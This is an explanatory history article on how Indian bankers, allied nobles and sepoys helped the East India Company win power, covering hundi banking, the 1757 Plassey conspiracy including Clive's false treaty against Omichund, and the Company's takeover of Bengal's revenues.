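# Indian financiers, allied rulers and sepoys in the East India Company's rise to power

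## What was the East India Company, and what was India like when it went to war?

The English East India Company was a London trading corporation chartered by Queen Elizabeth I in 1600. Between 1756 and 1818 it became the strongest power in India, and it governed much of the subcontinent until the British Crown took over in 1858. Most of the men who fought for it were Indian. Indian bankers advanced and moved much of its money, and Indian rulers and nobles repeatedly sided with it against their neighbours.

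Historians disagree about why the Company won. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, finds several rival explanations in the literature: that Indian states collapsed from within, that Europeans organised and fought better, that the Company was lucky to settle in a rich region, and that Indian merchants and bankers found it in their interest to back the Company. He thinks each explanation is partly true but none is enough on its own.

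### The Company

The charter gave the Company a monopoly of English trade with all of Asia and the Pacific. According to Qatar Digital Library's *A Brief History of the English East India Company 1600–1858*, the shareholders met in a General Court of Proprietors, while twenty-four elected directors, known as the Court of Directors, ran the daily business from London. The directors sent orders by ship to councils at the main Asian settlements, and each council managed several smaller trading posts, called "factories". When the ships left for Europe, the Company's agents stayed at the factories to sell the remaining stock and buy cargoes for the following year. The Company first wanted the spices of Southeast Asia, but turned to India because English customers liked Indian cloth, which the Company paid for with woollens, metals and silver.

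The Company was small in 1647, with 23 factories and 90 employees in India, according to Adam Matthew Digital's *Thematic Areas*, a guide to the Company's records. Three settlements later grew into presidencies, regional headquarters with their own governors, councils and armies. World History Encyclopedia's *East India Company* dates the post at Madras, on the south-east coast, to 1639–40, and the base at Calcutta, in Bengal, to 1690. Charles II received Bombay, on the west coast, as a wedding gift when he married a Portuguese princess, and he passed it to the Company in 1668. Bengal was the senior presidency from 1773, but Welsch (2022) points out in *The Company's Sword* that the Company built its first standing army and its first sepoy battalions at Madras. Sepoys were Indian infantrymen with European arms and drill.

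Accounts differ on when the Company gained the right to make war. John West, reviewing William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* for the Lowy Institute, says the founding charter granted it. Adam Matthew Digital credits Charles II, who after his restoration in 1660 allowed the Company to acquire territory and exercise jurisdiction over it, mint coins, command troops, form alliances, and make war and peace. Either way, the Company had the legal authority to make war for more than sixty years before the wars of the 1740s.

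London did not necessarily want to use this authority. For at least thirty years after the Company's first great victory, at Plassey in 1757, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as bad for a trading company, according to Roy, who cites the historian P. J. Marshall. But orders travelled by sailing ship, so a council in India could commit itself to a war before the directors in London had heard of the quarrel.

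### India after 1707

The Mughals, a dynasty of Central Asian origin, had ruled northern India since the sixteenth century, and their empire reached its greatest extent under the emperor Aurangzeb. The empire depended on its system for paying soldiers, in which the emperor assigned each senior commander the taxes of a district and could move him to another, so that no commander became entrenched in one place. Below the commanders, local landholders called zamindars collected the tax from the peasants and kept their own armed men. Within a few years of Aurangzeb's death in 1707, the empire was breaking up, and the commanders' tax assignments became family property that the emperor could no longer reassign.

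Roy describes two kinds of successor state. In the first kind, which included Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, the Mughal governor, or nawab, stayed on. He still professed loyalty to Delhi but built up his own treasury and army. Murshid Quli Khan did this in Bengal, Safdarjang in Awadh on the middle Ganges, and the Nizam (the title of Hyderabad's rulers) in the Deccan, the southern plateau. Arcot, the country around Madras, was a smaller state of the same kind. Its nawab, Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah, ruled in a long partnership with the Company's government at Madras.

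Elsewhere military men took over. The Marathas had served the Deccan sultans as commanders until the seventeenth century, when they made themselves independent under Shivaji. By the 1750s their leading figure was the Peshwa, a hereditary chief minister at Poona. He presided over a confederacy of warlord houses, such as the Sindhias and the Bhonsles. Each house had its own army and budget and was supposed to send tribute to the centre. In Mysore, in the south, a general named Haidar Ali pushed aside the Wodeyar rajas in 1761, and his son Tipu Sultan succeeded him.

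Roy estimates that the Peshwa had a yearly revenue of about £4 million in the mid-1760s, Bengal with its neighbours Bihar and Orissa about £2.6 million in the same period, and Haidar Ali about £0.8 million in 1770.

The strongest armies mostly came from dry, poor regions, while rulers with weaker armies held the richest land. This created what Roy calls a market for protection. A Maratha army would march into a rich province and demand a share of its taxes, and the ruler would pay, hire a protector, or try to split his enemies. When the Marathas invaded Bengal in 1742, they brought perhaps 80,000 men against the nawab's 25,000. In 1761 a coalition of Afghans, Awadh and the Rohillas (Afghan settlers in northern India) broke the Peshwa's army at Panipat, north of Delhi, leaving room for another protector. Rulers who turned to the Company in the 1760s were already familiar with buying protection.

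Historians disagree about whether this was anarchy. Victorian writers described a century of chaos that British rule put right, and Dalrymple's book revives part of that picture without the self-congratulation. Welsch rejects it, arguing that the provinces drifted away from Delhi because their own governments were growing stronger. Her explanation fits the early decades well but the end of the century less well, since Roy estimates that the combined revenue of Indian-ruled states fell from about £38 million around 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million in 1800. Some of that revenue was lost because the Company had taken territory, but Roy also finds that rulers were losing control of their own tax officers and commanders as they fought one war after another.

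### The wars, 1746 to 1818

The Company became a military power because Britain and France went to war in the 1740s and the fighting spread to their trading posts in India. In the table, "diwani" means the right to collect a province's taxes. A "subsidiary alliance" was a treaty under which a ruler paid for Company troops stationed in his state and gave up an independent foreign policy.

| Years | War or treaty | Result |
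|---|---|---|
| 1746–48 | War with France | The French take Madras; the peace of 1748 returns it |
| 1749–54 | The Company and the French back rival claimants in the south | Muhammad Ali, the Company's candidate, holds Arcot |
| 1756–57 | War with Siraj ud-Daula, nawab of Bengal | He takes Calcutta; the Company retakes it and defeats him at Plassey |
| 1760–61 | Last campaign of the Seven Years' War in the south | The French lose Pondicherry, their main base |
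| 1764–65 | Battle of Buxar; treaty of Allahabad | The emperor grants the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| 1767–69 | First war with Mysore | Haidar Ali reaches Madras and obtains peace on his terms |
| 1775–82 | First war with the Marathas | A Company force capitulates at Wadgaon in 1779; the treaty of Salbai settles little |
| 1780–84 | Second war with Mysore | Both sides hand back their conquests |
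| 1790–92 | Third war with Mysore | The Company, Hyderabad and the Marathas take half of Tipu's territory |
| 1798–99 | Subsidiary alliance with Hyderabad; fourth war with Mysore | Tipu dies defending his capital; a Wodeyar raja returns to a smaller Mysore |
| 1801 | Annexation of Arcot; treaty with Awadh | Awadh cedes about half its land |
| 1802–05 | Treaty of Bassein; second war with the Marathas | The Peshwa accepts a subsidiary alliance; the Company takes Delhi |
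| 1817–18 | Third war with the Marathas | The Company ends the Peshwa's rule |
| 1857–58 | Rebellion of sepoys and civilians in northern India | Parliament transfers the Company's powers to the Crown |

Up to 1784 the Company lost or drew about as often as it won, but from the 1790s, Roy notes, it won the battles that decided the political map.

The Company did so with very few Europeans. West, following Dalrymple, puts India's population at 150 million around 1600 and the number of British traders there at never more than 2,000. Roy's 1853 populations for thirteen regions add up to about 152 million, so it is safe to say that India had well over 100 million people in the years between. A Dutch traveller cited by Roy counted 3,000 men on the English side at Plassey, 900 of them Europeans, against 50,000 infantry and 18,000 cavalry. By 1805 the Company had more than 150,000 troops. Welsch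 estimates that 1 or 2 per cent of them were white officers, or about 1,500 to 3,000 men. There were also European private soldiers, but the great majority in the ranks were sepoys.

An army like that needed regular pay, often far from any treasury, and a steady supply of recruits. India had long-established markets for both.

### Bankers and the hundi

The French jewel trader Jean-Baptiste Tavernier, who travelled in India in the seventeenth century, wrote in *Concerning the Customs, the Money, the Exchange, the Weights, and the Measures* that only a very small village lacked a shroff, or money changer and banker. Changing money took skill because many kinds of rupee circulated, each at a discount that depended on its age and mint. Rulers did not control these discounts. In the 1760s, the nawab of Surat, the great western port, held that nobody could force the bankers to lower them, according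 to CAPASIA's *Understanding “Aunth” (આન્ટ) in the 18th century*.

Shroffs moved money with hundis. Banglapedia's *Hundi* defines a hundi as an unconditional written order from one person directing another to pay a certain sum to a named person. According to the Reserve Bank of India, hundis were used to send money to another place, to borrow it, and to settle trade. A *darshani* hundi fell due on presentation and a *muddati* hundi after a stated time.

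Banglapedia prints a real one for 2,000 rupees. It dates only from the early twentieth century, but the type is old. Brijkishore Bhargava wrote it in Jaipur and addressed it to the firm of Rikhabchand Bridhichand in Patna, some 900 kilometres to the east. The payees were the merchants Punamchand Harakchand. The payment works like this:

1. The merchants have 2,000 rupees in Jaipur and want them in Patna. They give Bhargava the coins, with a commission for his trouble.
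2. Bhargava writes the order. He gives the sum in figures and in words, then again as twice 1,000 and as four times 500, which makes it hard for anyone to alter.
3. The merchants send the paper to Patna, where the firm pays out 2,000 rupees in current coin and debits Bhargava's account.
4. The firm now has a claim on Bhargava. It can recover the money by writing a hundi on him the next time a customer in Patna wants to pay someone in Jaipur.

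No silver crossed the country. The order was also *sah-jog*, payable only to a *sah*, a respected merchant known in the market, so a thief would have had trouble cashing it.

States also relied on hundis, or bills of exchange, to move money. In the seventeenth century, Bengal's land revenue went to Delhi by bullock cart, which was slow and dangerous and left the province short of coin for a long time afterwards. Sending the revenue by hundi solved these problems. By the mid-eighteenth century, the Jagat Seths, bankers to the nawabs of Bengal, ran the largest house dealing in hundis.

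Generals used bills of exchange too. Tavernier once sold goods to Shaista Khan, a Mughal commander who was besieging a town in the Deccan. Shaista Khan's treasurer paid him with a bill on the city of Aurangabad, and the treasury there had the money ready when he arrived. He would have lost 2 per cent on the rupees it offered, but he haggled and got half of that back. A shroff who was short of cash then took the coins in exchange for a bill for the same sum in new silver, payable at Golconda fifteen days after sight. This let Tavernier move his money across the Deccan without carrying it, while the shroff in effect borrowed it until the bill was due.

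In *Hundi/hawala*, Marina Martin (2009) describes the hundi as an indigenous banking system whose central purpose was trade. This made it politically important, because the shroffs' network already connected the commercial cities and was open to anyone whose credit they trusted, including foreign companies.

### Soldiers for hire

Soldiering was a common second occupation in much of northern India. Kolff (2013), in *Peasants Fighting for a Living in Early Modern North India*, attributes this to the unreliable monsoon. A family that depended on one harvest spread its risk by sending a son to earn cash elsewhere. Weavers in the town of Baroda worked at their looms during the rains and joined the provincial army in the dry months. Villagers also needed weapons at home for protection against robbers, neighbours and tax collectors, and a village blacksmith could make a matchlock musket.

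The supply of such men was enormous. Kolff estimates that in the early seventeenth century at least 10 per cent of adult men were available as foot-soldiers for varying periods. The emperor Akbar's census of the 1590s registered 4 million armed retainers of the zamindars. These figures long predate the Company's wars, and the second is probably a better measure of how many men owned a weapon than of how many would march. Still, no Mughal emperor could employ more than a fraction of these men or disarm the rest.

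Peasants seldom enlisted directly with a state. They joined a broker, who was at first the head of a warrior clan and by the eighteenth century was usually a *jamadar*, who commanded the men he recruited and negotiated their terms with the ruler. Kolff stresses that common soldiers were far more loyal to the jamadar than to whichever state had hired them, and that brokers tried to keep other employers available. In the 1530s, when two rivals were fighting for the throne of Delhi, the Ujjainiyas, the leading recruiting clan of the time, split into factions so that they could serve either side. Kolff hesitates to call these soldiers mercenaries because he thinks the word means little before there were nations to be loyal to.

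Indian rulers also hired European officers, so widely in the later eighteenth century that Roy doubts European and Indian military knowledge can be treated as separate.

The best-known infantry of the north, the Baksariyas, took their name from Baksar, a pilgrimage town on the Ganges (the Buxar of the 1764 battle). A recruit of any caste could bathe there in a pool called the Tiger Tank to become a fearless warrior. Years later, he could undergo a second rite to shed the tiger and go home to his farm. According to Kolff, some Baksariyas were in the Company's pay by the 1710s. They were with Robert Clive, the Company's commander in Bengal, in 1757, and the next year he raised a battalion in their home district.

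## Who planned the overthrow of the nawab of Bengal in 1757?

In June 1757 the Company, a group of nobles and the largest bankers in Bengal removed the nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, and put his general Mir Jafar in his place. They bargained for about two months before the battle at Plassey, which lasted less than a day. Historians still disagree about who started the bargaining.

Much of the detail comes from people who profited from the overthrow. William Watts, who ran the Company's factory at Kasimbazar, near the nawab's capital of Murshidabad, negotiated the secret treaty. In *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno Dom. 1757* (London, 1760), he writes about himself in the third person and often praises himself. Robert Clive and several colleagues gave their accounts to a parliamentary inquiry fifteen years after the overthrow, and these appear in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select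 Committee* (1773).

### The quarrel over Calcutta

Siraj became nawab in April 1756, in his early twenties, when his grandfather Alivardi Khan died. He had real grievances against the English. Marshall (1996) explains in *The Origins of British Empire in India* that Company employees who traded on their own account claimed exemption from the nawab's customs duties and interfered in trades where he had granted monopolies. Calcutta was also growing fast, and the wealth of the Indian merchants who moved there was beyond his reach. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, the Company was preparing for war with the French and refused to stop. Roger Drake, the governor, let Krishnadas, the rich son of a powerful courtier, land in Calcutta, and then expelled the messenger who brought the nawab's letter about him.

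Richard Becher, who ran the Company's factory at Dacca, told the House of Commons that the shelter given to Krishnadas was a pretext. He thought Siraj would have marched on Calcutta anyway, because he wanted money and had heard that the town was rich. However, the Company's treasury there held only about £5,000.

Siraj took Kasimbazar on 4 June and Calcutta on 20 June. That night his guards locked their prisoners in a cell known as the Black Hole. John Cooke, the council's secretary and a survivor, testified that nearly 150 people went into a room about 18 feet by 14 and that 22 came out alive. People have argued about the episode ever since, but Cooke did not believe that the nawab had intended a massacre.

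Clive and Vice-Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded a Royal Navy squadron, brought troops from Madras and retook Calcutta on 2 January 1757. Siraj made peace in February. Under the terms printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, the Company's goods would travel free of duty, and the Company could fortify Calcutta and mint its own rupees. Clive said he would have got more if news of war with France had not just arrived. The French had a garrison at Chandernagore, a short way upriver, and he feared it would join the nawab.

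Siraj forbade the English to attack the French at Chandernagore. A small secret committee of the Calcutta council had to decide whether to attack anyway. Becher and Major James Kilpatrick voted for neutrality and Clive for an attack, while Drake, as Clive recalled, gave an opinion that nobody could understand. Kilpatrick changed his vote after Clive assured him that they could fight the French and the nawab at the same time. At court, Watts had won over the nawab's secretary, who worded a letter to Watson so that the English could take it as permission. The French fort surrendered on 23 March.

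Clive told the House of Commons that he had warned his colleagues they could not stop at Chandernagore. He had argued that because the English had established themselves in Bengal by force, the nawab would try to drive them out by force, so a "revolution" was necessary. He gave no exact date for this advice, but by his own account he was arguing for a change of nawab in the spring of 1757, perhaps before anyone at court had approached the Company.

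Siraj gave him some reason. According to Watts, the nawab hired the French soldiers who had escaped from Chandernagore and offered Bussy, a French commander in the Deccan, 20 lakh rupees (2 million, then worth about £250,000) to march into Bengal. He also told his ministers that he would behead or impale Watts if English troops moved.

### The plotters at court

Siraj had frightened the men who had served his grandfather. His favourites rose and fell within days, and men with property and rank had the most to lose.

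The richest of them were the Jagat Seths. The Mughal emperor had granted this title, meaning "banker of the world", to the head of a family of Jain bankers from Nagaur, in Rajasthan. Their banking house traded in hundis and managed the nawabs' finances. Marshall describes how the new regional states collected their land tax in cash through contractors, and bankers such as the Jagat Seths advanced money before the taxes came in. This made the house hard for a nawab to do without. It had also helped to replace a nawab before, when it supported Alivardi's seizure of the throne in 1740.

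By 1757 the head of the house was Mahtab Rai, who feared that Siraj would seize the family's fortune, according to the National Army Museum. History Weblog (2016) adds that Siraj had insulted him and suggests that Mahtab Rai may have thought of the plot first, but it is an unsigned general history and so weak evidence for the plot's origin. The evidence that the bankers took part is better. Jean Law, the French chief at Kasimbazar, who was trying to keep Siraj on the throne, listed the Seths with Mir Jafar among the men the nawab should have arrested. Mir Jafar promised the Seths nothing in the treaty, but they stood to gain a nawab who would leave their business alone.

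In Watts's account, Yar Latif Khan, an officer with some influence at court, was the first to approach the English. In late April he sent word that he had something important to say. Spies were watching Watts, so Watts sent his agent Omichund, a Calcutta merchant, to hear it. Yar Latif said that Siraj meant to attack the English as soon as he could. Yar Latif offered to join them if they made him nawab, and promised the Company land and enough cash to cover the losses at Calcutta.

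Soon afterwards Mir Jafar sent a confidant with a better offer. Mir Jafar was the army's paymaster and one of its senior commanders, and he had married Alivardi's sister. He was so afraid of assassination that whenever he had to go to court, he drew up his troops under arms with his son at their head. His messenger said that the leading officers had already decided to depose Siraj, and that the minister Rai Durlabh and two others would join if the English supported a new nawab. Watts recommended Mir Jafar over Yar Latif because he had more ability, a better reputation and wider connections. The Company chose Mir Jafar because he could bring more of the court with him.

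Rai Durlabh was the most reluctant of the plotters. He handled the treasury and knew it was low, because Siraj had kept an expensive army in the field for months. He feared the new government would promise the English more than it could pay, and proposed instead that the two sides split whatever treasure they found. Watts agreed. Rai Durlabh then realised he could expect a commission on payments made under a treaty but none on a division of the treasure, and he dropped the proposal.

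### The secret treaty

The Calcutta committee swore an oath of secrecy and sent its terms to Watts on 2 May. It wanted compensation for the Company and for Europeans who had lost property at Calcutta, and expressly excluded Indians and Armenians. Watts put both groups back in, hoping to prevent jealousy in the town when the money arrived. His draft of 14 May and the treaty that Mir Jafar signed compare as follows. The sterling values come from Ives (1773), *A voyage from England to India, in the year 1754*.

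| Recipient | Watts's draft, 14 May (lakh rupees) | Signed treaty, June (lakh rupees) | Signed sum in sterling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Company | 100 | 100 | £1,250,000 |
| English and other European residents of Calcutta | 30 | 50 | £625,000 |
| Hindu, Muslim and other Indian residents | 30 | 20 | £250,000 |
| Armenian residents | 10 | 7 | £87,500 |
| Omichund | 30 | none | none |
| Total | 200 | 177 | £2,212,500 |

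Between the two versions the Europeans gained 20 lakh, while the Indian and Armenian residents lost 13 lakh between them. Omichund lost everything.

Mir Jafar also promised to hand over the French factories and never let the French settle in Bengal again. He gave the Company the lands south of Calcutta as far as Kulpi, which it would hold and pay tax on like any other zamindar. He agreed to build no new forts on the river below Hughli, and to pay for the Company's troops whenever he asked for them. Hiring soldiers by the campaign was not unusual for a nawab in India, so he may have seen this clause as one of the more ordinary parts of the bargain.

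All twelve of these articles bound Mir Jafar. John Walsh, who carried the papers between Clive and Calcutta, told the House of Commons that there was also a thirteenth, in English, which contained the Company's obligation to Mir Jafar as an ally. The copy the Calcutta committee sent to London left it out. In 1762 Clive wrote to the directors that, to the best of his knowledge, no such article existed, but he later had to accept that it did.

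Watts needed to see Mir Jafar sign the treaty, but spies surrounded his house. On the evening of 5 June, Watts went to Mir Jafar in a covered litter of the kind that carried women. Mir Jafar swore to the treaty on the Koran and on his son's head.

The treaty omitted another 50 lakh that Mir Jafar was to donate to the army and navy. Becher told Parliament that he was the first to suggest rewarding the committee as well, since its members had "really set the whole machine in motion". Watts passed the suggestion on.

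### The false treaty

Omichund, properly Amir Chand, had grown rich in Calcutta by supplying the Company with goods and acting as its go-between with the court. He had reason to resent both sides. The English had locked him up during the siege of 1756 because Drake suspected him of encouraging the nawab, and when the town fell, the nawab's men took money and goods from him. In February 1757 he went to Murshidabad with Watts as an adviser.

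There Omichund worked for himself as well as for the conspiracy. On 16 May, according to Watts, he falsely told Siraj in confidence that the English were about to make peace with Bussy at the nawab's expense. Siraj rewarded him by ordering that his goods be returned and that he be paid 4 lakh that the raja of Burdwan owed him. Omichund had the order carried out the same night.

Ives reports that Omichund also demanded 30 lakh in a special article of the treaty and threatened to tell Siraj everything if he did not get it. Clive remembered a demand for 30 lakh and 5 per cent of the nawab's treasure, while Becher and a British Library catalogue note put the lump sum at 20 lakh. Mir Jafar disliked Omichund and, Becher said, would rather have broken off the treaty than pay him.

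Clive solved this by writing two treaties. The real one had no article for Omichund, while the false one, on red paper, promised him his money. Mir Jafar knew about the trick and signed both, the false one in front of Omichund. The committee members also signed both, but Watson refused to sign the false one, so Clive had a man named Lushington sign Watson's name.

Witnesses disagreed about whether Watson had let someone else sign for him. Clive thought he had, and Cooke remembered the admiral shrugging and saying that he had left them to do as they pleased. Lieutenant Brereton, who served under Watson, insisted that Watson had refused to sign or to let anyone sign for him, and had called the business dishonourable. Clive told the House of Commons that he would do it again a hundred times, because he had meant to disappoint "a rapacious man".

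Clive also said he had never heard of any promise by Watts to Omichund. This is hard to reconcile with Watts's draft of 14 May, which gives Omichund 30 lakh. Francis Sykes, another Company man at Kasimbazar, believed Watts had made a verbal promise. Omichund may have used his threat to get the sum into the draft. Even so, the committee had the sum in writing as a proposed term before deciding to cheat him.

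Walsh recalled that after Mir Jafar took the throne, Omichund asked very earnestly about the red paper, which was worthless. According to an old story, the shock drove him out of his mind, but he lived another ten years and died in 1767.

### The march to Plassey

The plot nearly collapsed in the second week of June. Siraj dismissed Mir Jafar as paymaster, and Mir Jafar stayed in his quarters among his troops. The nawab's loyal officers urged him to attack Mir Jafar at once, but other advisers, some of them in the plot, persuaded him to make peace. Both men swore on the Koran, Siraj not to harm Mir Jafar and Mir Jafar to fight for Siraj. Watts escaped on horseback, and Clive marched on 13 June.

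Clive did not know whether Mir Jafar would fight for him. He expected Mir Jafar to join him at Katwa with a large force, but received only letters saying that Mir Jafar had been obliged to swear not to act against the nawab, but would do so once the armies met. Clive called a council of war, by his own account the only one he ever held, and most of the officers voted to wait for better news. About a day later he overruled them and crossed the river. His army reached a grove at Plassey, about 100 miles north of Calcutta, early on 23 June.

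The National Army Museum counts 2,100 sepoys among Clive's roughly 3,000 men, who had ten field guns and two howitzers. Watts, who was present, puts the nawab's army at 15,000 cavalry and 20,000 to 30,000 infantry, much smaller than the 68,000 men reported by the Dutch traveller Roy cites. Watts also gives the nawab more than forty heavy guns. Frenchmen directed the nawab's artillery.

The nawab's guns opened fire at about six in the morning. They outranged the English guns, and Clive kept his men behind the mud banks of the grove, planning to fight his way out after dark if he had to. Around noon it rained hard. His gunners covered their powder, but the nawab's did not. When the nawab's troops advanced, thinking the English powder was wet too, cannon fire drove them back. Clive's detachments then took the high ground near the enemy camp one position at a time and stormed the last of it.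 The nawab's centre and right wing fled.

The left wing of the nawab's army, under Mir Jafar, stayed out of the battle. Watts describes a large body of cavalry that kept its distance all day and made no signal, so the English fired on it whenever it came within range. Clive learned only afterwards that these were his ally's men. Many later accounts say the divisions of Yar Latif and Rai Durlabh also stood still, which would mean that most of the nawab's army never fought. Watts names only Mir Jafar's division as standing aside, although he puts Rai Durlabh in command of the vanguard.

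The nawab lost about 500 men. The museum counts 22 killed and 50 wounded on Clive's side, and Watts says most of them were sepoys. A report in The Gazette gives lower figures, about 19 European and 30 sepoy casualties, but sepoys were again the majority.

Mir Jafar met Clive the next morning and went ahead to take the capital. Siraj fled and was soon caught, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed. On 29 June Clive entered Murshidabad with 200 Europeans and 300 sepoys and saw Mir Jafar take his seat as nawab.

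### The payments

The treaty sums and the donation to the forces came to 227 lakh, or about £2.8 million. Clive had believed Siraj's treasure was worth three or four million. Rai Durlabh turned out to be right about the treasury, and Mir Jafar, who could not pay at once, agreed to pay half within a few months and the rest over three years. Rai Durlabh received his commission. Watts says custom allowed 10 per cent but the English bargained him down to 5, and Clive says Rai Durlabh did not collect even that on every payment.

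Some of the compensation was profit. Cooke told the House of Commons that people thought the Company had received more than it lost, since it had also recovered a great quantity of its goods. The directors disagreed, because they counted the cost of the war against the Company's share. But they wrote in March 1758 that the sums for the residents of Calcutta much more than covered the residents' losses with interest, and they ordered any surplus to be paid into the Company's cash.

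There were also private gifts. Clive said that he had received about 16 lakh rupees from Mir Jafar, besides 2.8 lakh as a member of the committee and about 2 lakh as commander-in-chief, a total of nearly 21 lakh, or around £260,000. He thought that Watts had received about 8 lakh in all and Walsh about 5. Lushington, who had signed the admiral's name, got about 50,000 rupees, which Clive called very trifling. When the directors made Clive governor of Bengal in 1758, they added an allowance of £1,000 a year.

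No rule then stopped Company employees from accepting presents, and Clive maintained that his were an honest reward from a free and independent prince. But Mir Jafar was hardly independent, since he owed his throne to Clive's army.

### A court plot or a Company plot?

P. J. Marshall argues that the British won power by taking part in Indian political struggles. He writes that they hired out their troops to Mir Jafar and the conspirators, much as the French and English had done with rival princes in the south. Dawn's *A new look at the Plassey conspiracy* (2018), a review of a book by Sushil Chaudhury, names Marshall and Rajat Kanta Ray as historians who traced the plot to discontented nobles and bankers at court.

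Watts's account supports this view. He says that Yar Latif and Mir Jafar came to him, and that Mir Jafar's circle had already decided to depose the nawab. The lack of any plan from London, where the directors wanted their troops used only for defence, also supports it. Marshall argues that the Company's men in India usually had limited aims too, chiefly trading privileges and grants of revenue, and that they mostly did not consider removing rulers.

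But Watts had a motive for presenting the English as invited by the court. They had signed a peace with Siraj in February, and an invitation made breaking it look better. Even Watson, according to Brereton, thought it extraordinary to depose a man with whom they had so recently made a solemn treaty.

Chaudhury argues that the British planned the coup and brought the courtiers into it. His 1998 paper, excerpted in The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey*, relies largely on the Company's own letters. Watts wrote that the British could expect the plotters at most to "stand neutral" and wait for the result. On 11 June the Calcutta committee resolved to march at once, because delay might expose the plot and leave the Company to face the nawab alone. On 19 June, with Mir Jafar still silent, Clive was considering other allies: the Marathas, the raja of Birbhum, or the emperor's chief minister in Delhi.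 Chaudhury concludes that the British meant to remove Siraj with or without Mir Jafar.

The letters show convincingly that by June the Company was pushing for the overthrow and the courtiers were hesitating. They are less useful on how the plot began, since Mir Jafar had signed the treaty on 5 June and the approaches to Watts came weeks earlier. Chaudhury has a stronger argument for the earlier period, which is that the British were bribing people at court and reached more important men than the French did because they had more money and Omichund's help. Watts's use of the nawab's secretary is an example. Clive's testimony about the need for a "revolution" also supports Chaudhury's argument, although Clive was recalling events fifteen years later and was proud of the result.

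Clive's letters from Katwa can also be read as evidence against Chaudhury's argument. Clive told the committee that he would not cross the river unless Mir Jafar joined him, and the only alternative allies he listed were other Indian powers. In the end he relied on a promise and crossed, gambling that Mir Jafar would keep his troops out of the battle.

Weapons and Warfare, another unsigned history, takes a middle position, arguing that the courtiers would have tried to remove Siraj without the Company and that the British would have marched to Plassey without the courtiers. The first claim is plausible given how Alivardi had come to power, though Watts doubted that the nobles had the nerve to act alone. The second is harder to believe, since Clive hesitated at Katwa even with a signed treaty. It seems more likely that Clive and the plotters each wanted Siraj gone for their own reasons and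 made contact in late April, and that the Company then did most to hold the plan together.

Marshall himself allows that the British may have encouraged opposition to Siraj even before the fall of Calcutta. The disagreement is partly about what a partnership between the British and Indians implies. In *A Historian and his Times*, an obituary of Chaudhury, Marshall (2019) recalls that after the Vietnam War many South Asian historians read the emphasis on Indian partners as an apology for empire. Chaudhury also denied that Bengal was in crisis before 1757, and so rejected the idea that an internal breakdown drew the British in.

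Both accounts are compatible with the claim by Dawn's reviewer that the courtiers saw the Company as a minor trading concern that depended on their favour, and did not grasp what the navy and the British state could do to support it. According to Watts, however, Omichund warned Rai Durlabh during the negotiations that if the English army once got into Murshidabad, it would not leave for three years. Rai Durlabh still signed, and the Company removed Mir Jafar three years later, in 1760.

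## How did the Company turn Plassey into permanent control of Bengal's taxes?

In 1757 Mir Jafar promised to pay for the Company's troops whenever he called on them. Eight years later the Company held the right to all of Bengal's taxes and paid the nawab an allowance. This happened in several steps, most of which involved an argument over who should pay for soldiers.

### Mir Jafar's debts

Under the 1757 bargain, Mir Jafar owed about £2.8 million, which by Roy's estimate was more than a year's taxes from Bengal, Bihar and Orissa combined. He also had to pay his own army.

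Mir Jafar, the nawab, still needed the Company's army. In 1758 a Mughal prince, the future emperor Shah Alam, fled Delhi after a quarrel with his father and marched into Bihar with about 40,000 men. According to Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, an official nineteenth-century compilation, Clive went to relieve Patna at the nawab's request and found that the prince's army had almost entirely dispersed. Mir Jafar rewarded Clive with the rent that the Company owed for its lands around Calcutta, about 3 lakh rupees a year, so the Company now paid that rent to its own general.

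Mir Jafar looked for another protector, and in 1759 he secretly encouraged the Dutch to send seven ships from Batavia, their base in Java. Clive frightened him into signing an order for the ships to leave, then used it as authority to attack them. The Dutch lost on land and water and paid an indemnity. The French had already been beaten, so no other European power in Bengal could take the Company's place.

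By 1760 Clive had gone home, and both the Company and the nawab, Mir Jafar, were short of money. The new governor, Henry Vansittart, later defended his conduct in *A Narrative of the Transactions in Bengal*, which lists the troubles he found on arrival: a nearly empty Company treasury, mutinous troops at the nawab's capital and another invasion of Bihar by the prince. Mir Jafar's son had died, and the nawab's son-in-law, Mir Qasim, came to Calcutta with an offer.

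Under the treaty of 27 September 1760, Mir Jafar would keep his title and an income while Mir Qasim ran the government and later succeeded him. In return the Company would receive the taxes of three districts, Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong, to pay for its army. In his grant of Burdwan, Mir Qasim stated that he expected a force of 500 European cavalry, 2,000 European infantry and 8,000 sepoys. He also agreed to pay the rest of the old debt in instalments. Vansittart took the plan to Murshidabad with troops. Mir Jafar refused to be a nawab in name only and resigned, and Mir Qasim took his place in October.

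The Company had made a better bargain than in 1757. A nawab could always delay paying a debt, but the Company could collect these districts' taxes itself every year and keep any profit.

### The quarrel over private trade

Mir Qasim set out to become independent. Roy (2023), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, describes him as an able accountant who raised revenue by extracting more from the zamindars. CAPASIA's *Armenian Portfolio Capitalists and the Advent of East India Company Rule* describes how Gurgin Khan, an Armenian from a merchant family, reformed Mir Qasim's infantry along European lines.

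The Company's employees had long used its duty-free passes for their own cargoes. After Plassey they expanded further into Bengal's inland trade in goods such as salt, on which their Indian competitors paid duty. The nawab lost revenue and his merchants lost business as a result. Vansittart, who also traded privately, blamed the disputes on "our encroachments".

The Company's men also treated the nawab's officials as their own subordinates. At Patna they arrested Antoon, one of the nawab's tax collectors, for buying five maunds of saltpetre (less than 200 kilograms), because the Company had a monopoly on it. They sent him to Calcutta in chains. The nawab, Mir Qasim, protested that if his servants suffered such insults, "my writing can be of no use". William Ellis, the chief at Patna, sent sepoys to search the nawab's fort at Munger for deserters. When the garrison kept them out, the sepoys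 camped nearby for three months.

An older quarrel concerned Ramnarain, the governor of Patna. Two Company commanders had protected him when he refused to settle his accounts with the nawab, but the Company later gave him up. In *Report from the Committee*, a House of Commons committee recorded that one senior employee thought this affair was the main cause of the war, and that another defended handing Ramnarain over because the treaty gave the nawab that right.

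Trade probably mattered more, because the employees' profits depended on it. Vansittart went to Munger and agreed rules with Mir Qasim under which private English traders would pay duty. The council in Calcutta summoned its members from the outlying factories, rejected the rules and authorised the factories to use force against the nawab's officers. Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everyone. This cost him revenue, but it put Indian merchants on the same footing as the English. The council insisted that he bring the duties back.

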